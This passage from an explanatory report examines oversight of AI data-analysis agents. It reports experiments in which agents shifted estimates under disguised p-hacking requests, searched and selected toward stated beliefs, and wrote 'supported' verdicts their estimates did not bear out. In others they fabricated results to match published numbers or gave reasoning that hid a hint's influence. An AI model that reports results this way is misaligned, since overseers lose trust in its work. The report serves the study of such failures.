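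Many of the missed defects reflected gaps in the written instructions rather than auditors' blind spots. No reading by the first three groups of auditors caught 57 of the defects, and two AI raters judged that 44 of these involved behaviour the instructions had left open. An auditor cannot detect a departure from a rule that nobody wrote down, so auditing also depends on a precisely stated question.

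Ordinary code is a more reliable way to get a different kind of auditor, wherever a check can be automated. Dong tested a program that traces every number in a report back to the results file and the log, which is a strict test of grounding. It flagged all 49 reports in which the numbers did not match, but none of the 25 in which a false result appeared consistently in all three. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25.

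On 140 datasets with planted faults, automatic checks flagged 92, the AI auditor flagged 65, and the two together flagged 112.

### Stated reasons and executed code

The reasons in a record are the hardest part to trust, because a language model's explanation of why it chose an analysis is itself generated text and may not describe what led to the choice.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. Other research reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026) found that reasoning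 models are considerably more faithful than ordinary ones, but that a model's reasoning can look faithful while leaving out a key factor. The thinking can also differ from the final answer, which *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines in models whose weights are public. An overseer should therefore keep both the reasoning text and the finished report, without treating either as a full account.

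*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, because the hint may work by changing the reasoning itself. In one example, a model was asked whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. At first it wrote that mercury's high viscosity would stop the coin, and answered no. After a hint attributed to a professor, it wrote that mercury has very low viscosity and would carry the coin along, and answered yes. The new steps lead to the new answer, but a reader who saw only the second version would not know that the model had argued the opposite before the hint.

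The same could happen in a data analysis. If a prompt favors the hypothesis, an agent may write a good argument for excluding the workers who left from the data, and it may exclude them because of that argument. The overseer would still want to know that the agent argues differently under a neutral prompt.

What agents do is easier to establish. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), AI agents played poker and wrote down their estimates, the rule they were using and their decision before acting. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its stated decision only 0.7% of the time, and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4%. But the decisions often did not follow from the stated reasons. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning and wrote down a rule to raise at anything above about 22%, then decided to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength". When Haiku departed from its own rule,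 it nearly always played more cautiously than the rule required.

Careless measurement can make agents look much less faithful than they are. When Wang used a simple program to infer the decision from the agent's free text, the apparent mismatch with its actions was between 22% and 26%. The program often picked an option the agent had mentioned but rejected. Overseers should therefore ask for decisions in a fixed format that software can compare with the code.

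*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) similarly compares what coding agents changed on the computer with what they told the user. Most of the 14 configurations never took a shortcut and then reported the job as done. They differed more when a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex always went along without mentioning the contradiction, and Claude Code never did. Neither pattern would be visible from the agents' messages alone.

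Executed code is stronger evidence than a stated reason because the result depends on the code. If an overseer deletes the line that removes the leavers and reruns the script, the pass rate with training falls from 60% to 48%, whereas deleting the agent's explanation for removing them changes nothing. Running the code will also expose a false description of what it does, but not a false reason for doing it.

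An overseer often doesn't need to know the agent's motive, which code cannot reveal. If a log shows that the agent ran two comparisons and chose the more favorable one after seeing both results, that casts doubt on the reported p-value, even if the agent had an excellent reason for its choice. It is harder to judge an agent that looks at the data, sees who has left and then runs a single model. The log shows what the agent had seen before it chose the model, but not whether it would have chosen differently with other data. Replaying the agent on altered data can test that.

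Stated reasons are still worth recording, because an overseer can check them against the rest of the log. Suppose the agent logs that it dropped the leavers because they had no test score. The overseer can see whether the agent wrote this before or after seeing the pass rates, and whether it treated missing scores the same way in its other analyses.

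## Does an AI analyst bend its work toward a wanted answer, and at which step?

Suppose the company's training manager hopes the course worked and says so when asking an AI analyst to check. That hope could affect the analysis at three steps. During the search, the agent could run more models that tend to favour the course. At selection, it could headline the most favourable result from a balanced set. At the verdict, it could report every number correctly and still write that the course works when the numbers don't support that. Different remedies act on different steps, so an overseer needs to know which steps are affected by pressure for a wanted answer.

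Human experiments could not settle this question because nobody can assign researchers their beliefs at random. With AI agents, experimenters only have to change the prompt. The table compares four experiments that used this method. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises one of them, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher and colleagues, 2026).

| Experiment | Analysts | Pressure in the prompt | Room to search | What moved |
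|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | Two Claude and two Qwen models | A stated belief, or a request for support | Up to an hour, one main estimate | Belief: verdicts, modestly. Request: verdicts and p-values |
| Asher and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex | Requests for significant results, open or disguised | Depended on the study's design | Open request: nothing. Disguised request: estimates |
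| Miao and colleagues | Claude Code, repeated with Codex | A stated belief | 100 models, one chosen | Estimates |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex | A stated belief, or a request for support | One plan, then a full report | Belief: nothing detectable. Request: Claude Code's verdicts |

### Stated beliefs and requests for support

In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, verdicts differed only modestly between prompts that called the hypothesis plausible and prompts that called it implausible. Requests for support had a much larger effect. The share of runs with a verdict of "supported" was 34 percentage points higher under the most insistent request than under the sceptical prompt on the TV news task, and 66 points higher on the programming task. These figures compare the two extremes, and the gap between a neutral prompt and the most insistent request was smaller.

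On the soccer and programming tasks, agents that received the requests also tended to report lower p-values, while a stated belief in either direction made almost no difference. On the TV news task, the p-values varied widely under every prompt, and the requests barely shifted them. The verdicts on that task still moved by 34 points, which suggests that part of the requests' effect was on how agents interpreted their results.

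Asher and colleagues tested two AI agents on data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. According to Balani and Panda, both agents gave stable estimates under ordinary prompts and refused explicit requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. But when the prompt presented the search for such results as a way of reporting uncertainty, both agents carried it out. The estimates grew most in the studies whose design left the analyst the most freedom.

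An agent's refusal of an openly improper request is therefore poor evidence that it will refuse the same request in more respectable language. A user could write the more respectable version in good faith, because supporters of multiverse analysis recommend reporting a range of results. The problem arises when the agent keeps only the results at one end of that range.

### How a belief changes the search

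Miao and colleagues found that giving an agent a belief could be enough to bend its analysis, even though no prompt asked for a particular result. Their prompts described the agent as a scientist with strong views, for example that immigration laws should be tougher, and then asked for a rigorous analysis. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds, could see its earlier results before fitting more, and then reported one model.

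In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same average estimates on all four research questions. The averages moved apart over later rounds. The gap widened further when agents chose a final result, because they tended to pick one that suited their belief better than the average model in their last round did. Miao and colleagues attributed the divergence over the rounds to search and the widening at the final choice to selection. Both contributed substantially on every question.

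Here is an invented example of that calculation for the training course. The figures are the estimated change in the pass rate, in percentage points.

| | Average in round 1 | Average in round 10 | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that believe in the course | +1 | +4 | +9 |
| Agents that doubt it | +1 | −1 | −4 |
| Gap | 0 | 5 | 13 |

Search produces 5 points of the final 13-point gap, and selection adds the other 8. A reader who saw only the reported results could not tell how much each step contributed.

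The logs show part of what happened during the search. On the immigration question, the flow tends to give positive estimates and the stock tends to give negative ones. The odds that a pro-immigration agent used the flow were 2.2 times those of an anti-immigration agent, and the odds that it used the stock were 0.62 times. Across all the choices the researchers coded, the pro-immigration agents' relative preference for an option correlated at 0.72 with how positive its results were. The agents could learn from earlier rounds which options gave more positive results.

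On the immigration question, the two groups' final estimates differed by 0.020, or 2 percentage points of support for welfare for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. Human teams with opposing views differed by 0.028, so the agents reproduced 72% of the human gap. That percentage is only as reliable as the human gap, which researchers still dispute. The median estimate across all the models on the map was a fall of 0.17 percentage points, so the gap between the two groups of agents was about 12 times as large as the typical effect.

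The beliefs affected statistical significance even more. The average test statistics of the two groups of agents differed by 5.7 standard errors, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. An overseer who relied on a very small p-value to guard against a biased analyst would have been badly misled.

Miao and colleagues also tested whether the agents would disagree when there was no real effect to find. They shuffled the immigration figures among roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare. Agents with opposing beliefs still reported results that differed by 0.008, or 40% of the original gap. Shuffled data always contain some accidental patterns, and an agent that tries 100 models has many chances to find one that supports its belief.

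The gap was similar when the researchers used Codex, and it remained when they told every agent to estimate the effect of the immigrant stock on a combined score for all six welfare questions. The agents could no longer choose between stock and flow, but they could still choose the countries, years, control variables and statistical model.

### The same estimates with the opposite verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested a stated belief on the same immigration question but found no clear effect. In one set of runs, the prompt described the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The average estimate moved slightly away from that belief, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both Claude Code and Codex. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex.

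Those verdicts are weaker evidence of resistance than the estimates. With 20 runs in each condition, a rise from 2 to 5 is compatible with anything from a small fall in the true rate to a rise of almost 40 percentage points.

A second set of runs asked the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

| | Neutral prompt | Request for support |
|---|---|---|
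| Claude Code: estimates significantly negative | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| Claude Code: runs that supported the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex: estimates significantly negative | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Codex: runs that supported the hypothesis | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code changed its methods. For example, it adjusted for the type of welfare state in 25% of its models instead of 65%. But its estimates as a group stayed much the same. The share supporting the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could be chance or a small effect of the search that 20 runs cannot confirm. About three quarters of the estimates still failed to support the hypothesis, yet in 90% of its conclusions Claude Code said that the data supported it.

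The distribution of estimates showed almost no bias, but an overseer who read only the conclusions would have thought the evidence had reversed.

Alizadeh and colleagues don't treat this as deliberate deception. The prompt asked for results that fitted the hypothesis, and an agent that writes "support" may be describing only the results it was asked to pick. But a reader who sees the conclusion without the prompt cannot know that, and will take "support" as a judgement on all the evidence.

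The same kind of request can also lead to a cruder failure, fabrication. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that when Claude Code and Codex lacked some of what they needed to reproduce a published result, both normally said, correctly, that they could not complete the analysis. When the prompt asked for results close to the published ones, both invented plausible outputs and filled the gaps with numbers from the published paper. Grounding would catch those numbers, because no computation produced them, but it would not catch Claude Code's verdicts on immigration, because every estimate behind them was real.

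### What happened to the verdict rule

Each agent in the immigration experiment had to write a plan before running any analysis and finish by choosing between "support", "lack of support" and "not testable". The instructions did not say how to get from dozens of estimates to one of those answers, so some agents made up their own rules. A typical one was to declare support if at least four of the six policy questions gave a significantly negative estimate.

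If all six estimates are slightly negative but only one is significant, that rule gives "lack of support", while a rule based only on the direction of the estimates gives "support".

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mostly to its leaving out the verdict rule. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans contained an explicit verdict rule, and 10 of its 20 conclusions quoted one. Under the request for support, those numbers fell to 8 and 2. Claude Code actively loosened its criteria in only three runs. In one, it adopted a rule after seeing that 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the predicted direction. Estimates from the same data tend to point the same way, as the specification curve for hurricane names showed, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. In another run, it passed over the non-significant test that its plan had called for and used a looser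 count. In the third, it accepted a p-value of 0.10.

Their counts also let us check how much protection a rule in the plan gave. The table gives ranges because their count of supporting verdicts among the runs without a rule is "at least 10".

| Claude Code's plan | Supporting verdicts, neutral prompt | Supporting verdicts, request for support |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a verdict rule | 0 of 11 | 6 to 8 of 8 |
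| Contained no verdict rule | 2 of 9 | 10 to 12 of 12 |

No run with a rule supported the hypothesis under the neutral prompt, but at least three quarters of the runs with a rule did when the prompt requested support. The drop from 11 plans with a rule to 8 therefore explains very little of the increase in supporting verdicts by itself. If runs with and without a rule had kept their neutral-prompt rates, the 20 runs under the request for support would have produced about 3 supporting verdicts (12 × 2/9) instead of 18.

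The larger change came when the agents wrote their conclusions. They left out most of the rules from their plans, so a reader could not see whether the verdict followed from them. We can't tell whether dropping a rule caused the favourable verdict or whether the agent had already chosen the verdict and left out a rule that didn't fit. Some rules may also have been lenient from the start, since the agents wrote them after reading the request.

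Codex's plans went in the other direction. None had a separate section with a verdict rule under the neutral prompt, and three did under the request for support. But the runs that used an either-or rule rose from one to five. This rule declares support if either the stock or the flow of immigrants has a significantly negative effect, so there are two ways to get a supporting verdict by chance.

### Pressure on the report alone

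Balani and Panda tested the last step on its own. They gave an AI model a finished summary of statistical results and asked what the results showed, so the model had nothing to search for and no estimate to choose. They used four invented sets of results and four prompts, with 30 responses for each combination. A second AI model, which had the correct interpretation, judged whether each response got the substance wrong. The table shows the percentage of responses that did.

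| Results in the summary | Neutral | Asked for honesty | Asked for signs of significance | Asked for harsh criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect that a check explained away | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, in a large sample | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No significant effect, in a sample too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

The model rarely made results look better than they were, even when the prompt strongly encouraged it. In most of its errors on the small sample, the model correctly declined to claim an effect but then described the result as a credible finding of no effect, although 24 cases were too few to show that.

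When the effect was real, asking for harsh criticism harmed the model's analysis the most. The model questioned the sample size or found it suspicious that the effect was so consistent. A human reviewer might raise some of the same doubts, but the judge counted them as errors because Balani and Panda had built the data to contain a real effect. Still, an overseer who asks an AI to be as critical as possible to counteract its optimism may only replace one wanted answer with another.

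Tone changed much more often than substance. Harsh criticism never changed the model's conclusion about the effect that a check had explained away, but it made the tone more negative in 83% of responses, and a reader in a hurry may react to that tone.

These results seem to conflict with Claude Code's 18 supporting verdicts, but the tasks were different. Balani and Panda's summaries were short and stated whether the main result had survived a check. Claude Code had to draw each verdict from its own estimates, about 50 on average, without being told which should count most.

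### Why a belief mattered in one experiment but not the other

Miao and Alizadeh used similar belief prompts, and both teams asked about immigration and welfare. Their results most likely differed because Miao's agents had more opportunity to react to what they found. Alizadeh's agents had to write their plan before running anything and were told not to tune the results. This put them in roughly the same position as Miao's agents in the first round, when opposing beliefs also made almost no difference.

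The two teams also measured different things, which may explain part of the conflict. Miao and colleagues compared the single result each agent chose out of 100. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, and that average can stay the same even if the agent bases its conclusion on the most convenient estimate.

Several smaller differences would push in the same direction. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, which should produce a wider gap than comparing one belief with none. In their prompts, they reminded the agent of its perspective every round and encouraged it to trust its own judgement about which findings were credible. Alizadeh's agents had information that an earlier study had found no general effect, which may have made them more likely to reach the same answer.

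The models differed too. Miao's main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Alizadeh's agents ran on the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which may be less swayed by a stated belief. However, Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with Claude Code and Codex, so the effect is not limited to one company's models.

An experiment with a single model could separate these explanations by independently varying whether the prompt states a belief and whether the agent works from one plan or through ten rounds in which it can see its results. In every run, the agent would log all its estimates, name one main result and write a verdict. If the belief changed the main result only in the ten-round runs, the cause would be the chance to react to results. If it changed the main result in both kinds of run but not the average, the earlier conflict would be mostly about measurement. If it had no effect,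 the model or the wording would be the likely explanation.

The experimenters could also give each finished log to a fresh agent with the opposite belief and ask it to choose the main result. Both agents would then be choosing from the same search, so any difference would come from selection. Miao's runs cost about $1.68 each, so 200 would cost less than $350.

### When nobody states a belief

An analyst can also bring its own expectations. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents from different companies identical numbers under different labels. In the medical task, 20,000 invented health records showed whether each person had been exposed to something and whether they later developed throat cancer. The exposure was labelled as a COVID-19 vaccine, alcohol or an unnamed "exposure X". Yang had already asked the agents which of these was more likely to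 cause the disease. In two other tasks, on election fraud and the chances of a successful invasion, the labels were different countries' names.

The prompts contained no request for a particular answer. Across 1,800 runs, the agents were most likely to answer yes when the label matched their prior beliefs, less likely when it was neutral, and least likely when it contradicted those beliefs. Their numerical estimates shifted the same way. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) distinguish stability, where irrelevant cues leave a conclusion unchanged, from the ability to reach correct conclusions, since an agent can do well on one and badly on the other.

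Letting a prior belief affect a conclusion is not always a mistake. Suppose some data are three times as likely if an exposure causes cancer as if it doesn't. Two people can read these data correctly and still reach different conclusions. Someone who started at even odds should now think there is a 75% chance that the exposure causes cancer, while someone who started at odds of one to nine should think the chance is 25%, because three times one to nine is one to three.

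An overseer usually wants to know what the data add. If the agent's "no" partly reflects its own view that vaccines are safe, an overseer who shares that view and treats the answer as new evidence will count the view twice. The overseer can't tell this from the report, because nobody asked the agent what it believed.

Yang also found signs that, depending on the label, some agents searched more, chose other specifications or judged the same evidence differently. This was clearest in the medical task. The exposure did raise the risk of cancer, with an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9 after suitable adjustment. But the records also included medical visits and medication from after the exposure. Adjusting for those is the same mistake as comparing only the workers who stayed, and it could make the effect shrink or disappear. An agent that doubts the effect can therefore remove it with an adjustment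 that looks respectable.

When Yang made the intended quantity clearer and pointed out that the visits and medication came later, the labels had less influence, but some difference remained.

Agents may favour results that look interesting even when they have no prior belief to support, as they did with the imaginary employment programme. Gunsilius and colleagues conclude that agents' own caution about p-hacking cannot provide a statistical guarantee against selective reporting.

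### Which step each remedy reaches

A more precise question helps mainly by limiting the search. Yang's clearer instructions reduced the influence of the labels. But Miao's agents still diverged after the researchers fixed the quantity to be estimated, and the requests in Bertran's experiment produced wide gaps even though every agent was estimating the same quantity.

A plan covers both search and selection if it names the main result and is written before the agent sees the data. Miao's experiment gives good reason to expect this to work, because the beliefs had hardly any effect until the agents had results to react to. The plan helps less if the user has already asked for a particular answer, because the request can influence the plan.

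Reporting every defensible analysis makes it harder to select one convenient estimate, but it leaves open what to conclude from all the estimates together. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) puts the question as "What exactly do I conclude on the basis of this glorified robustness analysis?" The answer can change the verdict, as Claude Code's runs in the immigration experiment show. Each run had a plan and reported dozens of estimates, which is much of what supporters of commitment and of multiverse analysis ask for, yet the verdicts still went from 10% to 90% support.

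A complete record lets an auditor look for bias at all three steps if it includes the prompt, but it doesn't prevent that bias. Without a verdict rule, the auditor has no firm standard to compare the conclusion with.

The agent can still bend the last step, where estimates become a verdict, until someone sets the rule for that verdict. Leaving the rule to the agent is risky, because at least six of the eight Claude Code plans that had a rule still ended in the verdict sought in the prompt. It would be safer for the overseer to write the rule before any results exist and for ordinary software to apply it to the estimates, so that the agent can explain the verdict but not choose it.

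The rule also needs a third answer besides "supported" and "not supported", or it will treat small, inconclusive studies as findings of no effect. For example, the company could decide that a rise of at least 5 points in the pass rate would justify the cost of the course. The rule could then say "supported" if the whole 95% interval lies above zero, "not supported" if the whole interval lies below 5 points, and "cannot tell" otherwise. If both conditions hold, the rule should say that the rise is real but too small to justify the cost. When everyone is counted, the company's interval runs from a fall of about 18 points to a rise of about 10, so the verdict is "cannot tell", regardless of what the training manager hoped for.

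## Who decides which analyses are defensible?

Software can apply a verdict rule, but only to estimates that someone has already judged legitimate. The other remedies depend on the same judgement. An analysis plan does not help if it commits the analyst to a mistake, a multiverse analysis requires a rule for which analyses to include, the m-value compares a result only with analyses that passed a review, and an auditor needs a standard to apply.

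### Equivalent, unequal and uncertain options

Multiverse analysis suits arbitrary choices, where nobody has a good reason to prefer one option. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) argue in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that researchers often treat choices as arbitrary without checking. Options can differ in how accurately they measure something, which effect they estimate, and how precisely they estimate it. For instance, Orben and Przybylski studied how teenagers' well-being relates to their use of digital technology. About 80% of the variation in scores on one of their 25-item questionnaires was signal rather than noise, compared with about 14% for a single item. Noisy measures predictably weaken the measured association, yet their multiverse included more than 15,000 shortened versions of such questionnaires.

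Del Giudice and Gangestad sort choices by what is known about the options. The examples here come from the company with the training course.

| Standing of the options | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Two versions of the test that are equally accurate | Put both in one multiverse |
| Clearly unequal | The full test, or one question from it | Use the better option |
| Uncertain | The test or a manager's rating, when nobody knows which measures skill better | Analyse each separately and compare |

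Mistakes in this sorting multiply. Five forks with two options each produce 32 specifications. If one option is better at every fork, only one of the 32 (3%) uses the better option throughout. With three options at each fork, it is one in 243.

Padding can push the result either way. In this invented example, two specifications are sound and an analyst adds six weak ones.

| | Sound specifications that support the claim | Weak ones that support it | All eight |
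|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect, padded with noisy measures | 2 of 2 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Doubtful effect, padded with comparisons among stayers | 1 of 2 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 8 (88%) |

A reader who saw only the last column would trust the wrong result.

Del Giudice and Gangestad showed the first kind of damage with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation raised depression by 0.20 on a standardised scale. Four blood markers measured inflammation, one of them poorly. They first combined every option an unselective analyst might try. With 19 ways to use the markers, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers, this gave 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01. Only 27% of the estimates were significant, and some of those showed inflammation lowering depression.

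Much of the trouble came from adjusting for fatigue, which in these data was a result of both inflammation and depression. Among people who are equally tired, those with less inflammation tend to have more depression, because something has to account for their tiredness. The adjustment therefore creates a false negative link. When Del Giudice and Gangestad kept only the options they could justify, six specifications remained. All six were significant, with estimates between 0.14 and 0.16. (They fall short of 0.20 because the markers are imperfect.)

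But suppose the analysts don't know whether fatigue results from depression or contributes to it. If it contributes, they should adjust for it, and the six specifications that do so give estimates between −0.04 and 0.01, none of them significant. The analysts can't tell from these data which account is right, because both predict the same pattern of correlations. If they merged the specifications that adjust for fatigue with those that don't, they would report that "50% of specifications support the claim", which is not the result under either account. If they report the two sets separately, readers can see that the conclusion depends on whether fatigue is a cause or a result of depression.

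Del Giudice and Gangestad knew which six specifications were right because they had created the data. An analyst with real data who throws out 99% of the possible specifications has great power over the answer. Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that analysts must justify each classification with evidence or theory. That helps readers who can judge the justification, but an AI analyst can write a plausible one for almost any choice. It therefore seems safer to have someone other than the analyst classify the specifications.

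### One agent proposes and another rules

Gao and Xiao built this separation into agentic multiverse analysis, a method they designed after their experiment with 150 agents and then tried on ten published papers. After an agent has reproduced a paper's main estimate, a second agent lists every plausible option at every fork, including options that seem wrong. A validator then uses a fixed rubric to rate whether each option estimates the quantity the paper makes a claim about, whether it is statistically valid for the study's design, and whether it duplicates another option. The validator also picks the specifications to run and the method for calculating p-values, all before any alternative estimate exists. Another agent writes and runs the code, and a separate one checks it.

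The checking was necessary, since the code reviewers found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy. One agent had labelled an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, and its output would have looked plausible.

The ten papers came from one leading management journal. The agents listed 1,857 options, of which the validator rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The agents ran 1,755 specifications. The next table shows how many specifications kept the published sign, and how many of those also kept a p-value below 0.05. The last column comes from repeating the whole procedure with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol instead of Claude.

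| Paper | Same sign | Same sign and significant | Same sign and significant, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| B | 72% | 9% | 30% |
| C | 95% | 3% | 6% |
| D (first outcome) | 99% | 78% | 0% |
| E | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| F (main result) | 100% | 67% | – |
| G | 95% | 17% | 6% |
| H | 77% | 0% | 38% |
| I | 64% | 10% | 46% |
| J | 93% | 47% | 0% |

Findings usually kept their direction but often did not stay significant. Gao and Xiao did not draw the ten papers as one random sample, so these shares are weak evidence about published research in general.

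In three papers, the validator rejected an analysis choice behind the headline result. Paper C studied a treatment that applied to whole areas but calculated uncertainty as if smaller units within those areas were independent. If a law covers ten regions with 100 firms in each, anything unusual about a region affects all its firms, so the 1,000 firms provide much less information than 1,000 independent firms would. Correcting this raised Paper C's p-value from below 0.001 to 0.150 but left its estimates about the same size. Paper A adjusted for variables that the policy may have changed. Without those adjustments, the effect was about half the published size but still positive in all 216 specifications. Paper D relied on a subsample defined by a choice people or firms made after the treatment, which is the same kind of mistake as comparing only the workers who stayed.

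All three rulings follow standard advice, and a good statistician might well have made them. The authors may also have followed the standards of their time, since methods for this kind of study have changed a lot.

### When the validator is wrong

If a validator wrongly rejects an option, every specification that uses it is dropped. Unless someone publishes the reasons for the rejection, readers who see the final percentage won't know that anything is missing. If the validator wrongly accepts an option, the multiverse includes specifications that aren't defensible. A wrong ruling on how to calculate p-values does the most damage because it affects every specification.

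That last ruling made a large difference for Paper H. In the first run, the validator chose randomisation inference, which reassigns the treatment at random many times and checks how often chance alone gives a result as large as the real one. None of the 180 specifications was significant. In the second run, the validator chose the paper's own method, and 38% of specifications supported the paper. Gao and Xiao had a third model, GPT-6 Astra, rule on the same options, and it preferred the paper's method and called the randomisation test questionable. The drop from 78% to 0% on Paper D's first outcome has a similar cause. The second validator held that there were too few treated and untreated units for an informative p-value.

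The Claude and OpenAI validators gave the same rating to 221 of 334 matched options (66%). They agreed on 74% of options about estimation technique, but only 60% of those about what to measure and whom to include. The lower rate is worrying for the company, whose result depends on whom it counts. The validators agreed much more often where textbooks give a settled answer. On Paper B, all three models independently made the same ruling about how to handle a treatment assigned to groups. But models may agree because they share habits, so a unanimous ruling can still be wrong.

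Some disputes don't need a ruling, because researchers can test the disputed analysis on data with a known answer. Paper H's treatment was randomly assigned, so the agents could redraw the assignment and rerun the published analysis with no effect present. The estimates should have averaged zero, but they averaged about four fifths of the published estimate, which means the analysis picked up a difference that existed before the treatment. Removing that difference cut the estimate by about 40%. This is stronger evidence against the paper than the disputed 0%, and it doesn't depend on which validator is right about p-values.

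Such tests can also give reason to reject analyses that a validator approved. In Paper J, 91 specifications passed the rubric and gave significant results, but 90 of them also showed an "effect" before the action under study took place. An overseer who saw only the 47% figure would have thought the finding fairly robust.

Judging which analyses are defensible before the estimates exist only partly prevents a validator from favouring a convenient result, because the validator has access to the authors' choices and may have learned the paper's conclusion in training. Later corrections can also affect the result. The code reviewer for Paper A moved the comparison dates used in a test of the whole set of specifications, because most of the original comparisons overlapped with the real policy change. The reason was good, but the change lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.035.

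### The options nobody listed

A validator can rule only on analyses that someone has proposed. In Paper I, the treated and comparison groups were already drifting apart before the treatment, by nearly as much as the published effect. Claude's list included an adjustment for this drift, and 10% of its specifications supported the paper, compared with 46% for the OpenAI model, which never proposed the adjustment. In every case Gao and Xiao observed, a missing fork made the paper look more robust, although leaving out an option that favours the paper would make it look less robust.

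About a third of the 1,120 decisions from AI analyses did not match anything on a fixed list, and *ForkSCOPE* cites an example in which an unlisted decision changed the conclusion. Even when researchers build the list after the analyses are done, they tend to leave out rare choices. Alizadeh and colleagues note that the researchers in the human experiment on immigration left 59 decisions out of their statistical analysis because only one or two teams had made each of them.

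Leaving a two-option fork off the list halves the number of specifications. If an analysis has nine such forks and the list includes only six, the list gives 64 of the 512 possible specifications. Omitting a third of the forks therefore omits seven eighths of the specifications. Many of the missing specifications may give almost the same answer, since unlisted choices are often trivial, but nobody can know that without trying them.

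Most multiverses also leave out some of the decisions on their own lists. Gao and Xiao's agents found between 10 and 28 decisions per paper, but each grid varied only the four to eight that the validator rated most important and held the rest at a default. All 216 specifications for Paper A were positive, which is a strong result, but a defensible analysis outside that grid might still reverse the sign. Pooling the lists of several models, as Gao and Xiao recommend, would add some of the missing decisions, but not those that every model misses.

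### Choices with an answer key

Some analytic choices are plain errors, and in those cases a checked answer can replace a judgement. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cancer research. An agent running on GPT-5.4 had to test whether tumours with more mutations differ in purity. It detected a few extreme values but still fitted a straight line and reported a highly significant link. A rank-based test, which extreme values cannot dominate, found no significant link.

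The researchers built a set of 425 such tasks, called P-Bench, from published papers and teaching materials in economics, biology and medicine. An agent gets a question and a dataset but must choose the method. A hidden answer key contains the p-value and verdict from a reference analysis, which the researchers reran to confirm the results.

They also trained an agent, Fisher-R1, on separate invented tasks. For each of 27 statistical methods, an AI model wrote code that simulates suitable data and then applies the method to produce the answer key. The agent first learned from worked examples by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then practised on the tasks and received a reward for each answer. Nine tenths of the reward depended on how close the agent's p-value was to the one in the key, and one tenth on the verdict. The table shows average success on P-Bench for Fisher-R1, the model it started from, and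 GPT-5.4.

| Agent | Easy tasks: right verdict | Easy tasks: verdict and p-value | Hard tasks: right verdict | Hard tasks: verdict and p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B (starting model) | 79% | 41% | 52% | 24% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87% | 64% | 66% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 65% | 58% | 31% |

Training on checked answers clearly helped and let a small model roughly match a much larger one. Newer models may well score higher. The gap between the columns matters for oversight. Agents often reached the right verdict with a p-value far from the answer key's, so someone who checked only verdicts would have overrated them.

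Miao and colleagues left the choice of method out of the reward because they accept that several methods may be defensible for one task. They expect to detect an unsuitable method because its p-value will differ from the key's. But a defensible method can also produce a different p-value. The human teams that analyzed the soccer data, for example, disagreed about whether the effect was significant. If one team's analysis were the key, every team that disagreed with it would fail. An agent that learns to match one key per question may therefore become more reliable on settled questions but less useful for revealing which questions are unsettled.

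The keys are also only as good as the reference analyses. For the economics tasks, they come from the code that researchers deposited with published papers. Expert reviewers checked that each question, dataset and key matched its source, but a match does not show that the source's method was right. Gao and Xiao's validator rejected three of ten published headline choices even though the agents could reproduce all ten results.

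Even for the invented tasks, the answer key is the standard method's result, not the true effect in the simulation. In one task, 200 requests go to two groups of servers, and the agent must say whether their response times differ. The key's answer comes from a rank test (p = 0.018), and a comparison of averages (p = 0.071) counts as naive. The rank test suits the question as written, but a company that pays for total computing time might reasonably care about the average, so whether comparing averages is an error depends on the quantity being estimated.

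P-Bench covers single hypotheses tested at the 0.05 level. It does not test whether an agent corrects for running many tests or whether an effect is large enough to matter. Answer keys like these could catch an agent that mishandles extreme values, but they could not settle whether the company should count the workers who left.

### Analyst, model, expert or overseer

The analyst usually knows the data best. When the ten papers explained an important choice, Gao and Xiao's agents often found that the data supported it. But many of the most consequential choices got little or no discussion. An analyst who decides which analyses are defensible can also exclude the ones that would overturn the preferred result, and may do so sincerely. For example, the company's analyst could rule out counting everyone because people who left have no test score.

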